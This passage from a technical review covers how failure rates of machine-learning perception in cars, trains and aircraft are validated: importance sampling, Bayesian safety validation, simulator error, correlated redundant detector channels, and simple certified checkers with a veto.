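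The two industries also expose different people to the risk. A failure-free test has to run long enough that a system exactly at the limit would, on average, cause three dangerous failures. If the system is in control during the test, its passengers and everyone near it bear that risk, and most of them never agreed to it. Over 271 million miles, a taxi fleet no better than human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo could know that its fleet was better only after driving many of these miles, and a paying service cannot supply the evidence for its own first approval. The company therefore bases each release decision on a safety case that uses other evidence, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

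The developer also risks losing its whole investment in testing after a single crash, even if its average crash rate is low. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's automated driving programme ended after one of its development vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, another taxi operator, stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

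A railway can avoid most of the added risk by running the detector in the background while drivers remain responsible. But it then keeps paying the drivers whose work the system is meant to replace, for 11 years in the SIL 2 example. Staged encounters shorten the wait, and several railways could share a test site and its obstacles. They could also pool their operating hours. Ten railways with 50 trains each would collect the hours for SIL 2 in about 13 months if they all ran the same version of the detector under comparable conditions.

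## Simulation and targeted search for failures

Staging encounters with a real train is expensive, at an assumed €1,000 each. In a simulator, developers can create dangerous encounters without putting anyone at risk. Nobody has to label the images, because the program placed the obstacle. But simulated tests also take time. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours to simulate 2,000 manoeuvres of a driverless truck. At that speed, a million runs would take one and a half years on one machine. If failures are rare, almost all runs pass and reveal little, so researchers look for ways to concentrate the runs on dangerous situations.

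### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does this without distorting the failure rate. Testers choose dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, and then give each result a weight that cancels the exaggeration:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × sum of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all n tests,

where f(x) is 1 if the component fails in situation x and 0 if it passes, p(x) is the frequency of x in the operational profile, and q(x) is its frequency in the test.

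Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 appears in dense fog, and that a detector misses one in ten of these and no others, so its miss probability is 10⁻⁴. If testers draw situations from the operational profile, they need about 96 misses to estimate this probability to within 20 per cent, which takes about 960,000 runs. If they instead place half of the runs in fog, each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Of 2,000 runs, about 1,000 are in fog and about 100 end in a miss, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000 = 10⁻⁴. About 1,800 such runs give the same precision as the 960,000, a reduction by a factor of more than 500.

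The saving depends on where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses every person lying between the rails in clear weather, and that one obstacle in 2,000 is such a person, which makes the true miss probability 6 × 10⁻⁴. The chance that none of the 1,000 runs outside fog includes such a person is 61 per cent, and the estimate then stays near 10⁻⁴, six times too low. Its calculated uncertainty is still only about 20 per cent, because the calculation uses only the misses that occurred. If one run does include such a person, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 1.1 × 10⁻³, almost twice the true value. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but an applicant runs it only once.

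An upper limit that allows for unknown failures is therefore much higher than the estimate. If 1,000 runs outside fog show no miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003 on the miss probability there, which is 30 times the estimate. Lowering this limit to 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 runs outside fog. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known weakness, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

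The same arithmetic applies to tests on real roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) proposes skewing a field test towards conditions that make hazardous behaviour more likely, and suggests importance sampling to quantify the benefit. Suppose a component spends 5 per cent of its operating time in heavy rain or snow, and a test fleet spends half of its time there. If the applicant can show that dangerous failures occur only in such weather, 30,000 failure-free hours support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour as well as the usual 300,000 would, because both campaigns contain 15,000 hours of bad weather. If the applicant cannot show this, the skewed test needs 570,000 hours, because the fleet spends only half its hours in the good weather that makes up most of the operation.

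### Bayesian safety validation

In the fog example, the testers knew in advance where the detector was weak, whereas in Bayesian safety validation a program finds the weak spots during the test. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. The researchers varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced an image for each combination. The network failed if it did not detect the runway.

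After each round of tests, the program fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a statistical model that takes far less computing time than the simulator. For every untested combination, it predicts how likely the network is to fail and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then chooses three new tests:

- the combination with the most uncertain prediction, with a preference for combinations that are common in operation;
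- a combination on the boundary between predicted passes and predicted failures, with the same preference;
- a random combination from the predicted failure region, drawn according to its frequency in operation.

The preference for common combinations fades as the test goes on, so the program eventually explores the whole range. At the end, it evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 combinations and adds up the frequencies:

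P(failure) ≈ (sum of p(x) where the surrogate predicts failure) / (sum of p(x) over the whole grid).

On three artificial problems with known answers, 999 tests gave estimates within 1 per cent of the true value. When Moss and colleagues spread the same number of tests evenly or randomly, the estimates were off by 17 to 58 per cent on two of the problems. They also tried the three rules together and separately, with 90 tests, on a problem with two separate failure regions. The error was 3.6 per cent with all three rules and 4.4 per cent when they tested only the most uncertain combinations. It was 94 per cent with only the boundary rule, because that rule can get stuck on a single failure region.

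The runway detector failed 571 of 999 tests, which gave an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Random sampling would need about 16,500 runs to estimate a probability this small to within 20 per cent. Nobody knows the true value for this network, so it is unclear how accurate the estimate is.

The final figure counts predicted failures rather than observed ones, so for a target of 10⁻⁴, the surrogate must wrongly predict a pass in fewer than one in 10,000 of the situations that occur in operation. This becomes harder with more parameters. With six instead of two, a grid of the same fineness would have 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, and Moss and colleagues recommend other sampling methods for such cases. The published estimate also does not cover changes in weather or time of day.

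### Xwing's certification framework

The US company Xwing based its certification argument for vision-based landing on this method. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how engineers derive the permitted failure probability from a hazard analysis. The paper's example allows one undetected runway in 10,000 approaches. The engineers record every version of the data and the network, freeze the network, and estimate its failure probability with Bayesian safety validation. A certification team keeps a set of real images that the developers never see. In 2023, Xwing was using this work to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

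The example network has an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the permitted value. According to Durand and colleagues, the applicant could meet the target by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. The developers could instead improve the network, provided they learn only the general features of its failures and do not train on the test cases. Durand and colleagues also suggest flying some of the combinations the program selected, to check both the simulator and the predicted failure boundary.

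The requirement applies to a whole approach, but the estimate is the chance of missing the runway in one image from a random point of the approach. An approach produces many images, so the applicant must also define how many misses make an approach a failure. The estimate is best read as an illustration, because Durand and colleagues report it after 99 tests and Moss and colleagues after 999, and the two papers assume different distributions of angle and distance.

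The 3,488 real images in the certification set cannot make up for these weaknesses, because they come from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent test, even a perfect result would only support a claim that the miss probability is below 28 per cent. A claim of 10⁻⁴ would therefore depend almost entirely on the simulator.

### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

Two parameters can describe a simple landing approach, but a car in traffic meets many vehicles that can change their behaviour at any moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to this harder problem. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car under test to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, at selected moments and to drive normally the rest of the time. They weighted each crash by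 the probability of the vehicles' manoeuvres in normal traffic divided by their probability in the test. The training is "dense" because it leaves out all moments without a risk of a crash, which make up more than 99 per cent of the total.

The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Acceleration |
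|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

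Importance sampling is right on average only if every crash that can happen in normal traffic can also happen in the test. Even then, a badly trained test can give a wrong estimate. In one version of the training, the simulated traffic caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues could detect this error because they had also simulated 234 million tests in normal traffic. An applicant who uses the method to avoid such a long simulation would not have this comparison.

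Their normal traffic is itself a model based on recorded driving. The experiments varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or the light. The acceleration factors therefore apply to driving decisions and not to a network that recognises obstacles in images.

More recent work tries to make such estimates more reliable and easier to use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives an estimate with an error limit that holds for a finite number of samples. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes another approach, subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. If one run in ten brings the car within 5 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those brings it within 1 metre, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision probability is 0.001. At each stage,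 testers generate new runs from the most dangerous ones so far instead of waiting for a rare event. This requires a graded measure such as distance, not just a "detected" or "missed" result.

Practitioners who took part in the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques and named scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

### Finding failures without estimating their frequency

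Many search methods only find failures. Warner and colleagues tested how a commercial planning system for driverless trucks responds when another vehicle cuts in front. They added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. None of 2,000 random runs led to a collision, which supports an upper limit of 0.15 per cent on the collision probability per manoeuvre under the assumed errors. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose errors that are likely and lead to a collision. It caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A generative model that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous runs caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

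Both percentages measure how well the search works, not how often the truck would collide on the road. Reinforcement learning was efficient but tended to find one pattern of very unlikely errors, while the generative model found more varied and more likely errors. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attribute only the other five to the planning system.

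Testers would have to weight every result by its probability in operation and show that the search did not leave out a failure region to turn such a search into a failure rate. A search that finds no failures does not give an upper limit on that rate either, because the rule of three requires random tests. The number of failures can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* discusses a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the others differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

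### The simulator's own error

A simulator can be wrong in two directions, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out. If a component fails only in the simulator, engineers waste time on a false alarm. If it fails only in reality, the test creates false confidence. The second error limits the safety claim. Let p_sim be the failure probability in the simulator, and δ the probability that the component passes a simulated situation but fails in the real one. Then

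P(real failure) ≤ p_sim + δ.

If δ is 1 per cent, the upper limit on the real failure rate is about 1 per cent, even if p_sim is one in a million. Testers can measure δ by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing the results. They need 300 pairs without a false pass to show that δ is at most 1 per cent, and 30,000 to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴, which is as many real encounters as they would need to test the component directly.

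Developers therefore look for less expensive evidence that the simulator is accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. The studies compare sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, or safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 compare more than one of these. Comparing images alone cannot show whether the remaining differences change a test result. A synthetic pedestrian may look real to people but lack a detail that a network relies on.

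A simulator's model of braking or steering is easier to check than its camera images. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the simulator's error, at a stated confidence level, for each state of the system and each control input. This is practical for braking or steering, where a few numbers such as speed and position describe the state, but no comparably short description covers everything a camera can see on a railway line.

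The safe.trAIn project faced this problem with its obstacle detector. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that methods exist for measuring the gap between synthetic and real data, and that the project had a theoretical argument for dealing with it. But the project could not demonstrate that it had resolved the problem, and Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that does. Without such a demonstration, an assessor has little reason to count a synthetic image of an obstacle as a real encounter.

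### How much real testing remains

Simulation can still make real tests more informative. SureSim, a method from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), repeats each real test in the simulator and uses the average difference between the real and simulated results to correct the result of a much larger set of simulated tests. Suppose a robot fails in 10 per cent of its tasks, and the simulator gives the wrong result in 2 per cent of all tasks, with false failures as common as false successes. With enough simulated runs, 100 real tests then estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 450 would without a simulator.

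*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with real tests to narrow the range of possible failure rates, at a confidence level that holds even if the simulators are poor. For every possible failure rate, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before each real test. The simulators determine the size of the bet, and the real result determines whether it wins. Once the money reaches 20 units, the program rules out that rate at 95 per cent confidence. If the simulators are poor, the program wins less and can rule out fewer rates. In the experiments, the remaining range was on average 52 per cent narrower than with other methods, and 32 per cent narrower when there were at most 30 real tests.

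This advantage disappears when no test fails. A passed test can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate the program bets against. Reaching 20 units therefore takes n tests with (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, the condition behind the rule of three. Even with perfect simulators, ruling out a miss probability of 1 per cent takes 299 real encounters without a miss. An applicant who wants to use fewer real encounters has to justify the simulator's accuracy from knowledge of how the sensors, scenes and network work, which is evidence from design.

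Simulation can save more when a claim covers many separate conditions. Supporting a 1 per cent limit in each of the 144 combinations of conditions takes 43,000 encounters in total, which would cost €43 million to stage. Developers could run these in a simulator and stage only two real encounters per combination, for €288,000. The 288 real encounters would reveal any combination in which the detector passes in the simulator but always fails in reality. If it fails half of the time in one combination, there is a 25 per cent chance that it passes both real encounters there. If the real encounters reveal no false pass, they limit δ to about 1 per cent on average over all combinations, but only to 78 per cent in any one of them.

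## Redundant channels and independent checkers

Supporting a miss probability of 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million independent tests without a miss, and a simulator reduces that number only if someone can show it is accurate. Engineers have long reached such low probabilities in hardware by installing the same function twice. If two channels watch the track and the train stops when either reports an obstacle, the system misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it.

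Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the two fail independently. Both then miss the same obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and each channel needs only about 30,000 tests without a miss. To have 95 per cent confidence in the combined claim, a cautious assessor would ask for 97.5 per cent confidence in each channel, which raises the number of tests per channel to 36,900.

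Gottschalk and colleagues apply this to their trillion-euro estimate for labelling road images. Using two independent channels reduces the lower estimate of the number of images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, which would cost about €40 million to label. Using three channels reduces it to 1.5 million.

### The price of a small correlation

Let p be the probability that a channel misses an obstacle, and assume it is the same for both. The correlation between their misses is

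ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Solving for the probability that both miss, and replacing 1 − p by 1 because p is small, gives

p_system ≈ ρp + p².

Dividing the probability that both channels miss an obstacle by p gives the probability that one misses it when the other has, which is about ρ + p. With p = 10⁻⁴ and a correlation of 0.01, the second channel catches 99 per cent of the first one's misses, but the calculation for independent channels assumed 99.99 per cent. Together, the two channels therefore miss about one obstacle in a million, 100 times more than the target allows.

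| Correlation ρ | Miss probability allowed per channel for a system target of 10⁻⁸ | Tests per channel without a miss, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49,000 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A second channel can never make the system more than 1/ρ times better than one channel alone, however good the channels are. In the example that Gottschalk and colleagues calculate, where all correlations are 0.01, a third channel improves the system by only another factor of ten.

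### How often separate channels fail together

Software engineers tried redundancy in the 1980s by having separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and using a voter to compare the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that the versions failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs on average. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would, and Knight and Leveson rejected, at 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that the failures were independent. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed this.

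Butler and Finelli explain that two electronic units with separate housings and power supplies have little reason to fail in the same hour. Software is different because programming errors come from human reasoning, and no physical law prevents two teams from making the same mistake.

Two neural networks can likewise fail on the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this with pairs of small networks on two standard collections, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They varied whether the networks in each pair shared their training images, number of layers, or method of setting the initial weights.

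| Training images of the two networks | Letters: correlation of errors | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: correlation of errors | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73 to 0.74 | 72% |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 90% | 0.65 to 0.66 | 66% |

Varying the layers and the initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors, and using separate training images didn't lower it by much. Networks trained on separate images are each wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on 1.1 per cent of the images, but at a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on 6.5 per cent. The lower accuracy with separate images is odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues state that they trained every network on only half of the data.

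The networks' errors were most correlated on the images they classified most confidently. The correlation was close to 1 in the eighth of images with the lowest combined uncertainty and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the eighth with the highest. Wrong labels may explain part of this, since two networks that both classify a mislabelled letter correctly are both counted as wrong. For an obstacle detector, confident errors shared by both channels are the worst kind, because neither channel reports high uncertainty.

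Gottschalk and colleagues then trained two networks to make different errors, by penalising each for favouring the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. With five networks and a strong penalty, the correlation was still 0.43, and the weakest network got only 39 per cent of the letters right.

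Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation more than training them differently. When five networks each received a view of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, the correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty. Even the lowest correlation in the experiments would reduce the test data by at most a factor of ten. The exact values will not apply to real detectors, because these are simple tasks with error rates far above what is acceptable on a railway.

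More recent experiments are closer to the real task. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator. Errors, including false alarms, made up 19 per cent of the first detector's results. With two detectors, both made the same error in 10 per cent of cases, and with five, all of them did in 4.4 per cent. If five detectors as good as the first failed independently, they would all make the same error in only 0.03 per cent of cases. Combining related designs helped least. Two versions of the YOLO detector made the same error in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for the best pair of unrelated designs.

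Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared real sensors by running one detector on camera images and another on data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects around a car. They did not publish correlations, but the shares of objects that both, one or neither detector found are enough to calculate them.

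| Distance to the object | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 19% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 43% | 31% | 20% | 13% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62% | 43% | 35% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 62% | 58% | 48% | 0.51 |
| All | 54% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because an object reported in the wrong place counts as missed. The sensors do complement each other. For example, the camera alone found 17 per cent of the traffic cones but only 3 per cent of the trucks. However, the correlation rises with distance, which is a problem for trains because they need to detect obstacles hundreds of metres away.

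There is still a good argument for separate sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends two complete subsystems, one of which could drive with only radar and lidar, instead of merging all sensors into one channel. Mud on a camera lens would then not affect the radar and lidar subsystem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for isolated disturbances, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It holds less well when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when bad weather coincides with worn or displaced sensors. The applicant therefore has to find the shared causes of failure that separate sensors don't remove.

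### Proving that the correlation is low

An applicant could try to show by measurement that the correlation is small enough. For a target of 10⁻⁸ with two channels at 10⁻⁴, the second channel may miss only about one in 10,000 of the obstacles that the first one misses. Showing this takes 30,000 obstacles that the first channel missed. Since the first channel misses only one obstacle in 10,000, the testers need 300 million encounters, as many as for a test of the whole system.

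Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same result from the precision of a measured correlation, whose standard error is about 1/√N after N tests. If the whole system may fail with probability p_tol, each of two channels may fail with probability √p_tol, and the correlation must be no larger than that. This requires

N ≈ z² / p_tol,

where z depends on the confidence level. They give z² as 2.706 for 95 per cent confidence. But their formula describes a two-sided interval, for which z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84. The value 2.706 is 1.645², which belongs to a one-sided test, and their constant for 99.99 per cent confidence is also one-sided. A one-sided test is the sensible choice, because only a positive correlation makes the system less safe. For a target of 10⁻⁸ the two constants give 271 million and 384 million tests, so the conclusion stands either way.

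Butler and Finelli made the general argument in 1991. In the formula for the failure probability of a system with several versions, the probability that two versions fail together is a separate term, with no small factor to reduce it. Showing that the system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours therefore requires showing that each pair of versions fails together that rarely.

Butler and Finelli also warn against inferring independence from a test that showed no joint failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If they fail independently, two of them fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a one-year test has a 92 per cent chance of showing none. An analyst who then assumes independence underestimates the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. They argue that experiments can refute independence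 for unreliable systems but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

### Six channels on a driverless freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues at the University of Bremen and their Danish co-author use independence to calculate a failure rate for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. The trains travel at no more than 120 km/h, and the system may fail to report an obstacle at most once in 10⁷ hours, the highest rate within SIL 3. The calculation has four steps:

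1. Each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues judge from published results that no current channel gets below 2 per cent.
2. A module consists of two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. It misses an obstacle only if both do, with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. Three modules work side by side, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. All three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
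4. Twice in 24 hours, an obstacle appears or the images become too poor to use. The system therefore fails dangerously at a rate of 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times better than the target. (For a single module, Gleirscher and colleagues print a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but 2/24 × 0.0016 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip does not affect the final figure.)

The result depends on all six channels being independent, although all of them use camera images. Gleirscher and colleagues give each channel its own camera, processor and power supply. In fog or snow, the images lose their shapes or turn into noise, and they expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train. Two channels could still evaluate images in a similar way, so they determine which pixels were essential for each channel's result and check statistically whether the two sets are independent.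 If the sets are not independent, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

The test examines the channels' explanations, but the calculation is valid only if their misses are independent. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss an obstacle as dark as the ballast. The test might also reject a good pair, because two channels that both detect a person on the track are likely to rely on the same pixels.

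The design can tolerate very little dependence between its channels. With two demands in 24 hours and a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, all six channels together may miss only one obstacle in 830,000. Each channel alone misses one in 25, so the other five may all fail on only one in 33,000 of the obstacles it misses. In Nagao and Machida's simulator, the five detectors shared almost a quarter of the first one's errors. With the same share, the freight train would fail dangerously about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, more than 7,000 times the target. The Bremen design should do better, because half of its channels use no neural network and Gleirscher and colleagues would add radar and lidar to reduce the rate further. But it would have to do thousands of times better, and nobody has measured whether it does.

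Directly testing how often all six channels miss the same obstacle would take 2.5 million encounters. Gleirscher and colleagues probably make the task harder than necessary by assuming two encounters a day. If a train met an obstacle only once in 1,000 hours, the six channels together could be allowed to miss one in 10,000, a rate that testers can support with 30,000 encounters. That test would be expensive but possible, and it would not require assuming that the channels fail independently.

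The design has two other drawbacks. First, a false alarm from any single channel stops the train. If each channel raises one every 1,000 hours, the train makes an unnecessary emergency stop about once per week of continuous running. Second, under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults but not against errors in software or learned components. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

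### A simple component with a veto

A checker uses a second component differently. The learned component proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed, and the checker permits it or blocks it. If the checker blocks the action, the vehicle does something safe instead, usually braking. An unsafe action needs the checker's approval, so

P(unsafe action) ≤ P(checker permits an unsafe proposal).

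This formula includes neither the learned component's failure rate nor a correlation. If engineers can prove that the checker blocks every unsafe proposal, the learned component's errors endanger no one, however frequent they are. The applicant then does not need to test 300 million encounters, because the safety claim depends on a small program that conventional methods can verify. A checker that has only been tested gives a weaker guarantee, because the learned component might propose exactly the unsafe actions that the checker misses.

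Aviation has used a related design for decades. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one derived from the 747's control laws, and the simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design. The general form is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers define the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the system switches to that controller before the aircraft or vehicle leaves the set.

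This works if instruments can measure the state. On a road or a railway, the most important part of the state is whether something is in the way, and a learned perception system normally supplies that information. If the checker relies on the same perception system, it will let the vehicle continue towards an obstacle that the system has missed.

In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues say that a checker for a car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is danger, and prevent collisions over a wide range of conditions. They argue that a checker which interprets the sensor data itself cannot meet all three requirements. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple but may brake too late. Systems that use the car's full perception can brake in time and only when necessary, but they are too complex to verify.

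### Certified control

Chow and colleagues avoid this conflict by requiring the learned main controller to justify each action it proposes. With the action, the controller sends the checker a certificate containing selected sensor readings and a statement of what they show. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among readings but cannot invent any. The checker then tests whether the readings support the action, which is easy even when finding good evidence is difficult.

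The main example of certified control is a lidar in snow. Snowflakes reflect the laser, so a simple checker that counts nearby reflections would either brake for snow or overlook a motorcycle. In certified control, the main controller filters out the snowflakes by any method and submits a certificate made up of lidar points beyond the stopping distance. Each point is physical evidence that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker only tests whether the points cover the width and height of the lane without large gaps. If the controller wrongly removes a branch's reflections as snow, a gap remains where the branch is, and the checker rejects the certificate.

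The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker let the car drive through the confetti. When they altered the controller to filter out the cables as well, the checker stopped the car.

The checker has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the part of the controller that prepares the certificate. Chow and colleagues call such a checker potentially verifiable but report no proof. For comparison, they cite the operating-system kernel seL4, whose roughly 10,000 lines took 25 to 30 person-years to verify. At that rate, 82 lines would take about three person-months.

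The applicant must still trust the sensors, the brakes and the low-level control, but engineers already know how to assess most of these. The applicant also has to show a narrower claim than before by testing, for example that every dangerous obstacle blocks or reflects the laser beam.

The checker can rule out only obstacles too wide to fit in the permitted gaps between laser points. With the setting that Chow and colleagues describe, the certificate rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at a distance of 96 metres, the stopping distance of a car at 70 miles per hour. That excludes a car but not a motorcycle, and usually not a person. For a train that needs 652 metres to stop from 130 km/h, the same angle between laser points leaves gaps of about 6 metres at that distance, wide enough for a car. At 36 km/h the train stops within 50 metres, where the gaps are 47 centimetres wide,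 about the width of a person's shoulders. This kind of checker is therefore much more realistic for shunting than for a regional line at full speed, unless the train carries a lidar with much finer resolution.

### When a checker is not enough

A lidar certificate can show that the space ahead is empty, but not whether an object in it is dangerous. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap in the space certified as empty. A barrier arm may lie between two rows of laser points and go undetected.

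Chow and colleagues faced a harder problem in building a checker for lane markings. It tests whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and visible as bright edges in the camera image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by the driving system openpilot, but it also rejected lane lines where the markings were faded or hidden by other cars. They consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one, because lane markings are a social convention and no physical measurement determines where a lane is.

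Their checker might also accept a strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier as a lane line, so they added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. But the main controller calculates where the ground is, using an algorithm too complex for the checker to repeat, so the safety argument again depends on an unverified component. They hoped to have the controller certify the ground as well, but had not yet done so.

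*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a similar limit for monitors that compare the perception system's output with simpler sensor checks. A monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of that channel's errors, so the paper concentrates on wrong positions and speeds. If engineers give the monitor its own neural network to catch the remaining errors, it becomes a second channel. The formula ρp + p² then applies again, and they must show that the two networks do not miss the same obstacles.

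A checker also needs a safe action to fall back on. A train can usually stop, although an emergency stop may injure standing passengers, and stopping in a burning tunnel is dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway unnecessarily may cause a collision. Handing control to a human works badly because people stop paying attention when they have nothing to do. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its checker needs a second controller that can fly the aircraft.

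Where stopping carries a risk, false interventions count as dangerous failures, and the applicant has to bound them too. A checker that examines ten certificates a second and wrongly rejects one in a million brakes about once every 28 hours. To brake wrongly only once in 10,000 hours, it can reject no more than one good certificate in 360 million. Chow and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several certificates, which would make brief gaps harmless. The operator has to measure in service how often snow, dirt or a flock of birds causes longer gaps, because that depends on the weather and the line.

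## What can be shown from the design

Engineers can verify a checker of 82 lines because they can read it and know what each line is for. Nobody can read a neural network in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, which they revised in 2025, conclude that a learned component cannot support a demanding safety claim on its own. Their reasoning has four premises:

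1. Some systems may fail only extremely rarely.
2. Testing alone cannot show that a system fails so rarely.
3. The missing confidence has to come from understanding the design well enough to explain why the system is safe in all circumstances.
4. Nobody understands neural networks that well.

They therefore advise engineers to trust learned components as little as possible and to surround them with checkers and backups.

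### How far the argument reaches

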